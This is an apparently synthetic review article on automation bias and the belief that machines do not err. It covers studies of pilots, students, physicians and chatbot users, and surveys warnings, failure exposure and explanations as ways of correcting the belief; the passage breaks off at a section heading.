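# Correcting the belief that machines do not err: failure experience and explanations of fallibility

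## The belief that machines do not err

An automated decision aid detects, diagnoses or recommends, while a person makes the final decision. Examples include cockpit warning systems, programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and chatbots that answer legal questions. People often expect such aids to make no errors, or almost none. A person who holds this infallibility belief has little reason to check an aid's output and is likely to act on its mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked for ways to correct the belief since at least the 1990s.

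In an early flight-simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots an engine fire to deal with and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. An engine fire is evidently confusing even without automation, since 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. But as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of those given the automated advice followed it, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it.

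### Errors, checks and reliance

The pilots who shut down the good engine made a commission error by following an aid's wrong advice. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the aid did not report it. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after an omission error. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew failed to intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* uses the accident to show the harm that misplaced trust can cause.

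Verification means checking the aid's output against independent information before acting on it. For the pilots, that meant reading the engine instruments. Complacency means checking an aid less than its real reliability warrants. Some researchers infer complacency only when an operator has missed an error. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, object that this is somewhat circular because it makes the supposed result of complacency part of its definition. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they ought to.

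Suppose that an aid is wrong with probability *p*, that acting on wrong advice causes a loss *L*, and that a check takes effort *c*, measured in the same units as *L*, and always exposes the error. Checking is then worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is larger than *c*. If the aid is wrong 6% of the time, a check is worthwhile when the loss from a mistake would be more than about 17 times the effort of checking. Someone who believes the aid never errs sets *p* at zero, so no check seems worthwhile, however large *L* is. The belief can therefore make users complacent even if they are not lazy.

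In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite errors in relying on automation. Misuse, also called overreliance, is relying on an aid when it would be better not to. Disuse is rejecting or ignoring an aid when relying on it would give better results, as when paper mill operators refused to work with automated controllers. These terms are now applied to language models too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, so they made the same kind of commission error as the pilots.

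### The authority hypothesis

In 1996, Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka proposed three reasons why people use automation inappropriately. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues later built a general theory around these reasons in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001). People may accept an automated aid's answer to avoid the effort of gathering information. They may feel less responsible when a machine shares the task. Or they may believe the machine is more reliable than they are themselves and defer to it as they would to an expert, which Mosier and Skitka called the authority hypothesis.

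If people defer to a machine because they think it is the better judge, evidence that it errs should make them defer less. But people who defer to save effort may know that it errs and still not check it.

In *Automation*, the final report of a research project for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which students flew a simplified simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could give faulty information or miss events, and that all their other instruments were always accurate. Six times during the session, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed the wrong recommendation an average of 3.92 times out of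 six, and only one of them never did. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events.

Skitka asked these students afterwards how accurate the aid's recommendations had been. Their average estimate was about 82%, below the true figure of 94%. So they did not think the aid was infallible, but they still made errors by following it. This is hard to explain by the authority hypothesis alone.

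Students' beliefs about the aid still seem to have influenced their behavior somewhat. Students made more commission errors if they agreed more strongly that the aid helped them to respond accurately (a correlation of 0.59) or that it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). In Skitka's table, students who gave higher estimates of the aid's wrong recommendations made fewer commission errors (−0.44), although she interprets this result the opposite way in her text. These correlations come from 39 students who answered after the task, and some of them may have based their opinion of the aid on having followed it.

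Skitka and her co-workers also directly studied the belief that computers make better decisions than people, and their results varied between studies. Jovchevski and colleagues report that this belief strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice in early work, where participants could easily see all the relevant data. In a study from 2000, the link was fairly weak. The researchers suggested that attention and effort matter more than belief when contrary information is harder to obtain. If so, changing people's beliefs should help most where checking is easy.

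### The perfect automation schema

In three experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) measured how infallible people take machines to be, using a visual detection task. In the version that the same researchers describe in their 2001 report, participants saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, for three quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a camouflaged soldier, and participants had to say whether one was there.

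In the prediction study, researchers told participants that their aid was imperfect, then asked them to estimate how many errors it would make in 200 trials. Participants expected about 14 errors (7%) from a machine and about 46 (23%) from a human. Guessing would produce roughly 100 errors, so participants credited the human with real skill but still expected more than three times as many mistakes as from the machine. Without a comparison group that heard no warning, we can't tell whether the warning lowered expectations at all, but much of the belief in machine infallibility clearly remained after it.

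Students in the 2002 experiments also said that they favoured automated aids over human ones, yet their performance showed more disuse of the automated aids. Dzindolet and colleagues explained this mismatch by supposing that people hold a "perfect automation" schema. (A schema is a ready-made set of expectations that a person brings to a new case.) Someone who expects a human colleague to make 46 errors will accept the first few, but may treat the same few errors from a supposedly near-perfect machine as a sign that it doesn't work. On this account, the same belief can lead to misuse while the aid seems to be working and to disuse once its errors show. Correcting the belief by pointing out errors therefore risks pushing people from misuse into disuse.

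Researchers at first only inferred the schema from behaviour. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that measures it in two parts. One part measures high expectations, with items such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The other measures all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is useless, with items such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

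In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. Scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking correlated only weakly, so people who expect a lot from machines often don't dismiss a machine after one mistake. All-or-none thinking predicted how far trust fell after the aid erred, but high expectations did not. Huber and colleagues concluded that the two may be separate constructs, and that all-or-none thinking is probably the better measure of the schema. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) still describes the schema as high initial expectations together with low forgiveness after a failure.

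The difference between the two parts matters for correction. A warning that an aid will make some errors is meant to lower high expectations. It may have no effect on people who think a machine that errs is broken, and they are the most likely to abandon a useful aid.

### Trust, verification and the final decision

An intervention might change what people say about an aid, how often they check it, or what they decide in the end, without changing the other two. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about the aid shape trust, which is an attitude, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid. People act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but leave it switched off because engaging it takes too long. Presumably, some people who distrust an aid also go along with it because they have no time to do anything else.

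When the stakes are high, people's decisions can be inconsistent with how much they say they trust a machine. During the Iraq War in 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had complied with the system's threat classification even though they had seen for themselves that some of its displays were wrong.

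Another of Skitka's studies suggests that verification and the final decision are also separate steps. She gave 70 students a written version of the engine problem. The flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing, and the student had to choose which one to turn off. Each student made 18 such choices, with varying stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka inferred that people in the simulator had followed bad advice because they never checked it against the gauges, rather than because they checked the gauges and discounted them.

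That inference is reasonable but probably too general. The average combined two groups, one that leaned towards the computer and one that leaned towards the gauges, so deference to machines may be real in some people and absent in others. A written scenario also puts the contrary evidence directly in front of the reader, whereas people at a busy console can look at such evidence without taking it in. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish weak automation bias, in which a user follows the aid without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which a user knows of that evidence and follows the aid anyway. More checking would help with the weak form but would not be enough for the strong one.

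In an experiment on correction, a warning may lower people's trust ratings without making them check more, and people who do check more may still make the wrong decision. A study that reports only one of these three outcomes doesn't show whether the other two changed.

### Attention and workload

Some complacency has little to do with belief. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in novices and experts alike, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, their term for the tendency behind omission and commission errors. If they are right, correcting the belief that machines do not err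 would achieve little.

There is fairly strong evidence that attention affects complacency. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which highly and constantly reliable automation made people most complacent when they had other tasks to do, but reliability made no difference when they had a single task. Other researchers suspected that operators weren't looking at the automated task and moved it to the centre of the screen, but complacency persisted. Merritt and colleagues note that workload can draw attention away from an aid even when trust in it is low, and that neglecting a very reliable aid in favour of one's own tasks may be quite rational.

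Their own survey supports this. The researchers asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems under high workload. Attitudes towards monitoring correlated with the answers (0.42 in size) and helped predict them even after the researchers accounted for general trust in machines and both parts of the perfect automation schema. However, the respondents were answering about imagined situations and may behave differently at a console.

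Workload can't fully explain automation bias either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces. Automation bias probably has several causes, whose relative importance varies with the job. If so, correcting the belief that machines do not err can remove only part of the bias, and a smaller part where operators are busy.

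Researchers have tried three main ways of correcting the belief. The simplest is to tell people that the aid can fail. The second is failure exposure, in which trainers make the aid fail during practice so that trainees see its errors first-hand. The third is a fallibility explanation, which explains why and under what conditions the aid makes errors.

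## Telling people that the aid can fail

Warnings are easy to provide. A supervisor can give one in a sentence, a manufacturer can display one on the screen, and an employer can build a course around one. People who are warned learn that the aid makes mistakes without experiencing any.

All the students who used the aid in Skitka's flight simulator were told that it could fail, and they believed this, yet nearly a quarter of them followed all six of the aid's wrong recommendations. Because no group used the aid without the warning, the study can't show whether the warning prevented some errors, though it may have, but many errors remained.

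### Briefing students about automation bias

Skitka then tested whether a stronger message would work better. She recruited 144 students for the same simulator task, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. As before, she warned all of them that the aid could err, but she varied what she told the groups to do about it.

Skitka told some students that they *could* check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, which was her usual instruction. She told others that they *must* check every recommendation. She briefed the rest on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated aids, and described the omission and commission errors that result. She explained that they could avoid these errors by watching the instruments even when the aid was silent and by verifying everything it recommended. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each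 recommendation.

The aid gave six wrong recommendations and failed to announce six events. The crews (Skitka counted a student working alone as a crew of one) made the following commission errors:

| What the students heard | Average commission errors, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| They could verify | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| They must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Briefing on automation bias | 2.59 | 1.72 |

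The briefing reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instruction, but briefed crews still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. Neither the "Verify" label nor a second crew member made a difference. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and nothing Skitka tried changed them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*.

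It is less certain that the briefing worked better than a plain order to verify. In her NASA report, Skitka gives an F statistic (the variation between groups divided by the variation within them) of 12.80 and says that the briefed crews differed from both other groups. But the means and standard deviations in the same report, with 32 crews per group, give an F of only about 3.8. (The variation between groups is about 12.6, so she may have printed that figure instead of F.) Chance alone would still produce an F that large only about 3% of the time, and the gap of 1.25 errors between the briefing and the usual instruction would still be statistically significant. The gap of 0.72 errors between the briefing and the order to verify would not be, unless other parts of the design explained much of the variation, and Skitka found no significant effect of any of them.

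A briefing could reduce commission errors but not omission errors because a wrong recommendation appears on the screen, and a student who remembers the briefing can check the gauges at that moment. When the aid misses a problem, nothing appears, so the student has to keep scanning the instruments throughout the flight to catch it, while also tracking the target. The briefing included an instruction to do this, but it didn't increase the attention students had available.

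Skitka recorded what the crews did but not how often they looked at the instruments, so the briefed crews may have checked more or may simply have obeyed the aid less. Her report also doesn't give the number of *correct* recommendations that each group rejected. This matters because the aid was useful in her earlier experiment, where students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and students without it to about 84. A briefing that persuaded people to ignore such an aid altogether would eliminate their commission errors but make their overall performance worse.

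### Instructing pilots

Pilots have more training in cross-checking instruments than students do, and more reason to care about the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They varied how much the pilots would have to account for their performance, on the theory that accountable people check more. The variation had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

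The researchers found this link between feeling responsible and checking more only when they went back through their data, and it may run the other way. A careful pilot probably checks more and also feels more responsible, whatever an experimenter says beforehand. The link therefore doesn't establish that training should instil a sense of accountability.

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues later tried the automation-bias training and the prompt to verify on professional airline crews. In 2001 they reported that neither reduced errors. The students' improvement didn't carry over to the people the training was meant for, perhaps because the pilots already knew most of what was in the briefing.

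### The 2010 verdict on training

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and these experiments provided much of the evidence on briefings then available. Their conclusion is fair if "prevented" means eliminated. No instruction in these studies came close to eliminating commission errors, and none affected omission errors.

But the evidence doesn't show that training does nothing, although the sentence is easy to read that way. Skitka's briefing reduced one of the two kinds of error in students. Readers can miss this partial success because the verdict treats both kinds as a single bias.

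The review's verdict also doesn't rule out failure exposure. In 2008, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found that trainees checked an aid more carefully if they had met its failures during practice, although some complacency remained. The review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is compatible with that result because it treats complacency separately from automation bias and concludes only that "simple practice" can't overcome complacency. Practice in which the trainer deliberately makes the aid fail is not simple practice. More checking also doesn't guarantee fewer wrong decisions, so Manzey could consistently hold that failure exposure reduces complacency and that no training prevents wrong decisions entirely.

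### Why people accept a warning and carry on as before

One possible reason is that the warning raises people's estimate of the risk, but not by enough. If people weigh the effort of a check against the risk, they will check only when they believe the error rate is above *c*/*L*, where *c* is the effort of a check and *L* is the loss from a mistake. Suppose *c* is a tenth of *L*, so the threshold is 10%. A person whose believed error rate rises from 1% to 6% after a warning is still below the threshold and still has no reason to check.

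This might explain a good deal in laboratory studies, where students lose nothing by being wrong, but it doesn't explain Skitka's results very well. Her students thought that about 18% of the aid's recommendations were wrong, three times the true rate, and the gauges were on the same screen. At that rate, checking the gauges would have been worthwhile if avoiding a mistake mattered more than about five and a half times as much as avoiding the effort of a glance. The model fits pilots even less well, since a mistake could kill them.

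A shortage of time and attention seems to explain those cases better. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who have little confidence in a language model may still accept its output unchecked when a task demands more thought than they can spare. Such people don't need to be told again that the model errs.

Telling people to verify is also of little use if they wrongly believe that they already do. The pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who expects the instruments to confirm an alarm, and later falsely recalls that they did, will sincerely report having verified it.

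Something similar may happen with AI advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using an AI system. The system made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Students like these could agree that AI makes mistakes and still not recognise one when it misleads them.

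Finally, a general warning can correct the belief that a machine never errs without changing the belief that it judges better than a person. Dzindolet and colleagues warned students that an aid was imperfect, but the students still expected it to make less than a third as many errors as a human. Someone who believes that an aid is fallible but much better than any person has a reason to defer to it, and may well be right to do so.

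### Disclaimers on AI systems

Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is much like Skitka's "Verify" label, which appeared with both right and wrong recommendations and had no effect.

A label that appears on every answer may remind users that some answers are wrong, but however they react to it, it can't help them choose which answers to check. The chance that a labelled answer is wrong equals the overall error rate. If that rate is 6%, a user who obeys the label has to check about 17 answers to find one mistake.

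Compare a flag that appears on 80% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones. At the same error rate, the system would flag about 14% of its answers, and about a third of those would be wrong:

(0.80 × 0.06) / (0.80 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.94) ≈ 0.34

A user who checked only the flagged answers would find four fifths of the mistakes with about a seventh of the work. These figures are invented, but any flag that appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones makes checking more efficient to some degree. Explaining the conditions in which an aid fails could do the same, if people can recognise those conditions when they arise.

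It is hard to build a good flag for a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues note that indicators of certainty affect how much people over-rely on AI, but that current models can't reliably express their own uncertainty. The models also state fabricated facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, so the quality of the writing doesn't help readers tell when to check an answer. Users of an older warning system could at least compare it with a gauge, but someone reading a chatbot's answer may have nothing to compare it with until they look for it.

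Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging overreliance on a language model in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They asked 400 people online to answer logic questions from a law school admission test or to estimate quantities from images. Participants answered each question alone, received the model's advice, and then answered again. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve *appropriate* reliance, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. This is roughly consistent with people becoming more reluctant to follow the model without getting much better at spotting its errors.

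### Physicians trained in the use of AI

A course can do more than a disclaimer because it can teach people what a language model is good at and how to test what it writes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically. The eligibility rules in DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* required at least 10 hours of instruction, including hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

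Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The recommendations were optional, and about 70% of the participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

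According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025) in the AEA RCT Registry, physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, choosing the best diagnosis, and proposing next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On choosing the single best diagnosis, the two groups averaged 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

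These averages probably understate the harm of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the entire loss came from the other three and averaged about 28 points there. But the physicians clearly didn't copy everything. If they had adopted the wrong diagnosis every time, their average for the best diagnosis would have been closer to 45% than to 76%. Some of them caught the errors, and some presumably never opened the recommendations.

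The trial provides good evidence that wrong advice harms the work of physicians who have taken an AI course. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with either sound or flawed advice. The effect of training on automation bias would then be

(untrained, sound − untrained, flawed) − (trained, sound − trained, flawed).

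The trial measured only how much wrong advice lowered the scores of trained physicians, which was 14 points. The course was a considerable success if untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, but it gave no protection against wrong advice if they would also have lost 14. The finding that "even" trained physicians were vulnerable is compatible with both possibilities.

It's also unclear what kind of intervention the course was. Physicians who practised evaluating a language model's output may well have seen it make real mistakes, and so experienced failures as well as being taught about them. The test was also unusual because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, presumably a much higher rate than the physicians had met before. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but physicians who had seen a long run of good advice might be less likely to notice each one.

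A related trial shows the opposite problem. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 60 physicians in Pakistan who had also been trained in AI, including language models. The researchers randomly gave half of them a language model in addition to conventional resources. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, and both groups took about the same time per case.

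But the model working alone outscored the physicians who were using it by 11.5 points. They must have rejected, overlooked or failed to ask for much correct advice, which is disuse. On these cases, a course that only made physicians warier of AI would probably have lowered their scores. This trial doesn't measure the effect of training either, because all of its participants took the course before the researchers divided them into groups. Both trials suggest that trained physicians still find it difficult to tell the model's good advice from its bad advice, and that a general reminder that it can be wrong does little to help them.

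### Awareness as a legal duty

European Union law nonetheless gives awareness a formal role. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, so the law doesn't depend on awareness alone. These duties are not yet in force. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2028 to some other high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies but has been weakened. It originally obliged organisations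 that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect in late July 2026, they only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. Employers don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level of competence, according to AI Campus in *EU AI Act* (2026). An employer can therefore comply by offering a course, without checking whether the staff who take it catch more of the system's mistakes.

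## How one observed failure changes belief and checking

A user may hear once that an aid can err and then watch it get one answer after another right. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the effect as a feedback loop. Each correct output raises trust a little, and a user who trusts the aid more puts less effort into checking it. As long as the aid is right, skipping a check saves work and does no harm, so the user skips more of them. The researchers liken this to "learned carelessness", in which people become careless because carelessness keeps being rewarded.

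A second loop has the opposite effect. When the aid fails, the user trusts it less and checks it more. Manzey and his co-authors expected this loop to be much stronger than the first, and the trust ratings in their experiment support this. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. In one group, trust rose over 20 correct diagnoses, then fell to slightly below its starting level after a single wrong one. In another group, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start, and trust took about 20 correct ones to recover.

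The idea that good experience gradually reduces checking has less support. Students who had seen no failure didn't check significantly less as the session went on. Three of the 22 who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the first wrong one, compared with six of the 22 who had seen only five. The first loop predicts the opposite, though the difference could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, students looked at fewer readings over time, but they mostly dropped readings that were useful rather than necessary, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness. Still, the students had recently practised checking, and the sessions lasted a few hours at most. Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits usually develop over months or years.

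### A worked illustration

A small Bayesian model shows why one failure might outweigh many successes. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose that a new user thinks there is a 50% chance that the aid never errs. If it does err, the user has no idea how often, and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The aid then gives 20 correct outputs. An infallible aid would do this with certainty. For a fallible aid with an unknown error rate *θ*, the probability is the average of (1 − *θ*)^20 over all values of *θ*, which is 1/21. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the aid is fallible falls from 1/2 to

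(1/21) / (1 + 1/21) = 1/22.

If the aid is fallible, the chance that its next output is wrong is (errors seen + 1) / (outputs seen + 2), which is also 1/22. Multiplying this by the chance that the aid is fallible gives an expected error rate of about 0.2%.

Now the aid fails. An infallible aid can't fail, so the user drops the hypothesis that it is infallible, and the expected error rate rises 42-fold to (1 + 1) / (21 + 2) = 2/23, or about 8.7%. A sceptic who never believed in infallibility would have gone from about 4.5% to the same 8.7%, which is less than double. Most of the believer's increase therefore comes from losing the belief in infallibility.

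If an error is 100 times as bad as having to do a check, checking is worthwhile when the expected error rate is above 1%.

| Outputs so far | Believer's expected error rate | Sceptic's expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 correct | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| 20 correct | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 20 correct, then 1 wrong | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 40 correct, 1 wrong | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 198 correct, 1 wrong | just under 1% | just under 1% |

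In this model, the believer stops checking after nine correct outputs, whereas the sceptic would continue until the 99th. The failure moves the believer back across the threshold, so the believer resumes checking. It doesn't immediately change what the sceptic does, because the sceptic was still checking. Both then have reason to keep checking until the aid has given about 200 correct outputs in all.

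How long the effect lasts depends strongly on how absolute the belief was. Many people presumably think that a machine *almost* never errs, so they can attribute one failure to bad luck. If the user's favoured hypothesis is an error rate of one in 1,000 instead of zero, one failure raises the expected error rate from 0.3% to 6.0%. But the expected rate falls below 1% again after only 34 more correct outputs, compared with 178 for the user who had believed in a perfect machine. People prone to all-or-none thinking would react more strongly than the model predicts, since they would take one failure to mean that the aid is broken.

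### Unnoticed failures

The user in the illustration finds out whether each output was right. A user who has stopped checking may not notice an error and will then count it as another success, so learned carelessness can continue even while the aid is failing.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn when nobody tells them the right answer. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most experiments the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to accept advice 67% of the time from a model that had been consistently right and 21% of the time from one that had been consistently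 wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so constant error did not make participants less likely to accept the model's advice. Participants tended to rely heavily on the adviser from the start, and to rely on it less only when they had evidence of errors.

Feedback wasn't always enough either. In the first experiment, the model argued against the participant's own answer to a final question, chosen because the participant was unsure about it. Among students who had just seen the model get all four questions wrong, 61% still switched to its answer, compared with the 40% or so that Jones and colleagues estimate would have switched by chance. A Bayesian with the sceptic's prior would have put the chance of another wrong answer at 5/6 and, with only two answers to choose from, kept their own. The students had noticed the errors, since they rated the model as often wrong. The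 researchers suggest that fluent argument can distract people from a poor track record. If so, seeing a chatbot fail may correct people's beliefs about it without fully correcting their decisions.

### Early and late failures

The order of events makes no difference in the Bayesian model. Twenty correct outputs and one failure give the same 8.7% estimate whenever the failure occurs. People may instead give extra weight to their first or most recent experiences with an aid.

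*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several models of learning using data from 240 students. The students classified ships with the help of an automated aid, found out each time whether its advice had been right, and estimated the chance that its next advice would be right. One model was Bayesian and updated as in the illustration, but without a separate hypothesis of infallibility. Among students whose estimates clearly favoured one model, the Bayesian model fit best for 0 to 9%, depending on the condition.

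The most successful model assumes that people keep two running estimates of the aid's reliability and update each of them by the same rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* sets how fast the estimate moves. People normally go by the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. In a condition where the aid started out 90% reliable, the average *α* was 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average gap needed for a switch was 0.31. If someone with these values was certain of the aid and then saw it fail once, their slow estimate would fall to 97% and their fast one to 65%. The gap of 32 points is just enough for a switch, so this person would expect errors 35% of the time. After one correct output, the gap would be too small for a switch,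 and the expected error rate would drop to about 3%. It would fall below 1% after 37 correct outputs. This person reacts much more strongly to the failure than the Bayesian believer does, and regains trust in the aid much sooner.

Giving more weight to recent events makes sense if an aid's reliability changes, for example because of bad weather or a cyberattack, and it did change in most of these experiments. But even in the condition where reliability stayed at 75%, the Bayesian model fit best for only 4% of participants with a clear result. A sizeable minority showed no sign of learning, perhaps because some weren't trying. The experiments don't test the most important feature of the illustration, the sudden loss of belief in an aid's infallibility, because the aids made mistakes too often for anyone to hold that belief for long.

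Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, varied the timing of errors while keeping their number fixed. In an hour-long simulation of driving a farm vehicle, 120 younger and older adults kept a marker centred by hand while an automated system warned them of deer ahead. They could check the system by holding down a key that showed the view outside, but they couldn't control the marker while holding it. The system made 11 errors in 240 fifteen-second periods. The errors were spread throughout the hour for some participants, limited to the first half for others, and limited to the second half for the rest.

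The three cases differed only in when the system made its errors, and participants trusted it least when the errors came in the second half of the hour. Older adults also judged it less reliable in that case, but younger adults' estimates of reliability didn't depend on timing. Participants checked more when errors came throughout the hour than when they all came in the first half, which suggests that spacing failures out keeps people checking for longer.

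Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, also found low trust after late errors. They showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had classified, either for military security or for social media moderation. The system made one mistake at the beginning, at the end or at a random point, or none at all. Trust averaged 3.01 out of 5 when the mistake came at the end, slightly below the 3.11 when it came at the beginning. It was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake at the end. However, the significant differences that Freel and colleagues list, all from the military setting, are between a severe late mistake and either a mild mistake or none, so they don't show that a severe mistake reduces trust more at the end than at the beginning. Severity may also affect checking largely independently of the expected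 error rate. Users who see a severe mistake can learn that errors do more harm than they had thought, which makes checks worthwhile at a lower error rate.

Both of these studies measured trust only at the end, so people who saw errors late had little or no time to regain it. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) followed 208 people through 14 legal cases. They judged each case before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly each time, but reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors. Kahr and colleagues infer that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

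This can happen even if people give first impressions no extra weight. In the Bayesian illustration, a user who sees a failure on the third output then expects errors 40% of the time, compared with about 13% after a failure on the thirteenth, because more successes came before the later failure. The expected error rate after an early failure also falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Trust recovered in much the same way in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, where a language model got the third of 20 trivia questions wrong.

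Some researchers have proposed that the first failure reduces trust more than later ones, especially after a long run of success. In experiments by Lee and Moray in the 1990s, which Sanchez recounts, a failure reduced trust considerably if the automation had been working well, but had little effect if it followed other failures. In the illustration, likewise, a second failure straight after the first would raise the expected error rate from 8.7% to only 12.5%. But Lee and Moray also found that trust began to rise during a long series of failures, which the illustration can't explain. Sanchez suggests that people had grown used to a faulty system.

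In his own experiment, Sanchez compared how many people checked just before and just after each error. He found a notable increase after the first error only when it followed half an hour of perfect performance. In the other groups, most people were already checking when the session began, so few were left who could start after a failure. Sanchez had also told everyone that the system was "very reliable, but not perfect", and everyone had seen it miss one deer and raise one false alarm during training. Nobody could have begun the session thinking it infallible, so the experiment probably understates the effect of seeing a system fail for the first time.

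## Training with an aid that gives wrong advice

Failure exposure lets trainees first see the aid fail during training, where a wrong decision harms nobody. Much of the direct evidence on this method comes from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which ran its experiments using a simulated spacecraft.

### The simulated spacecraft

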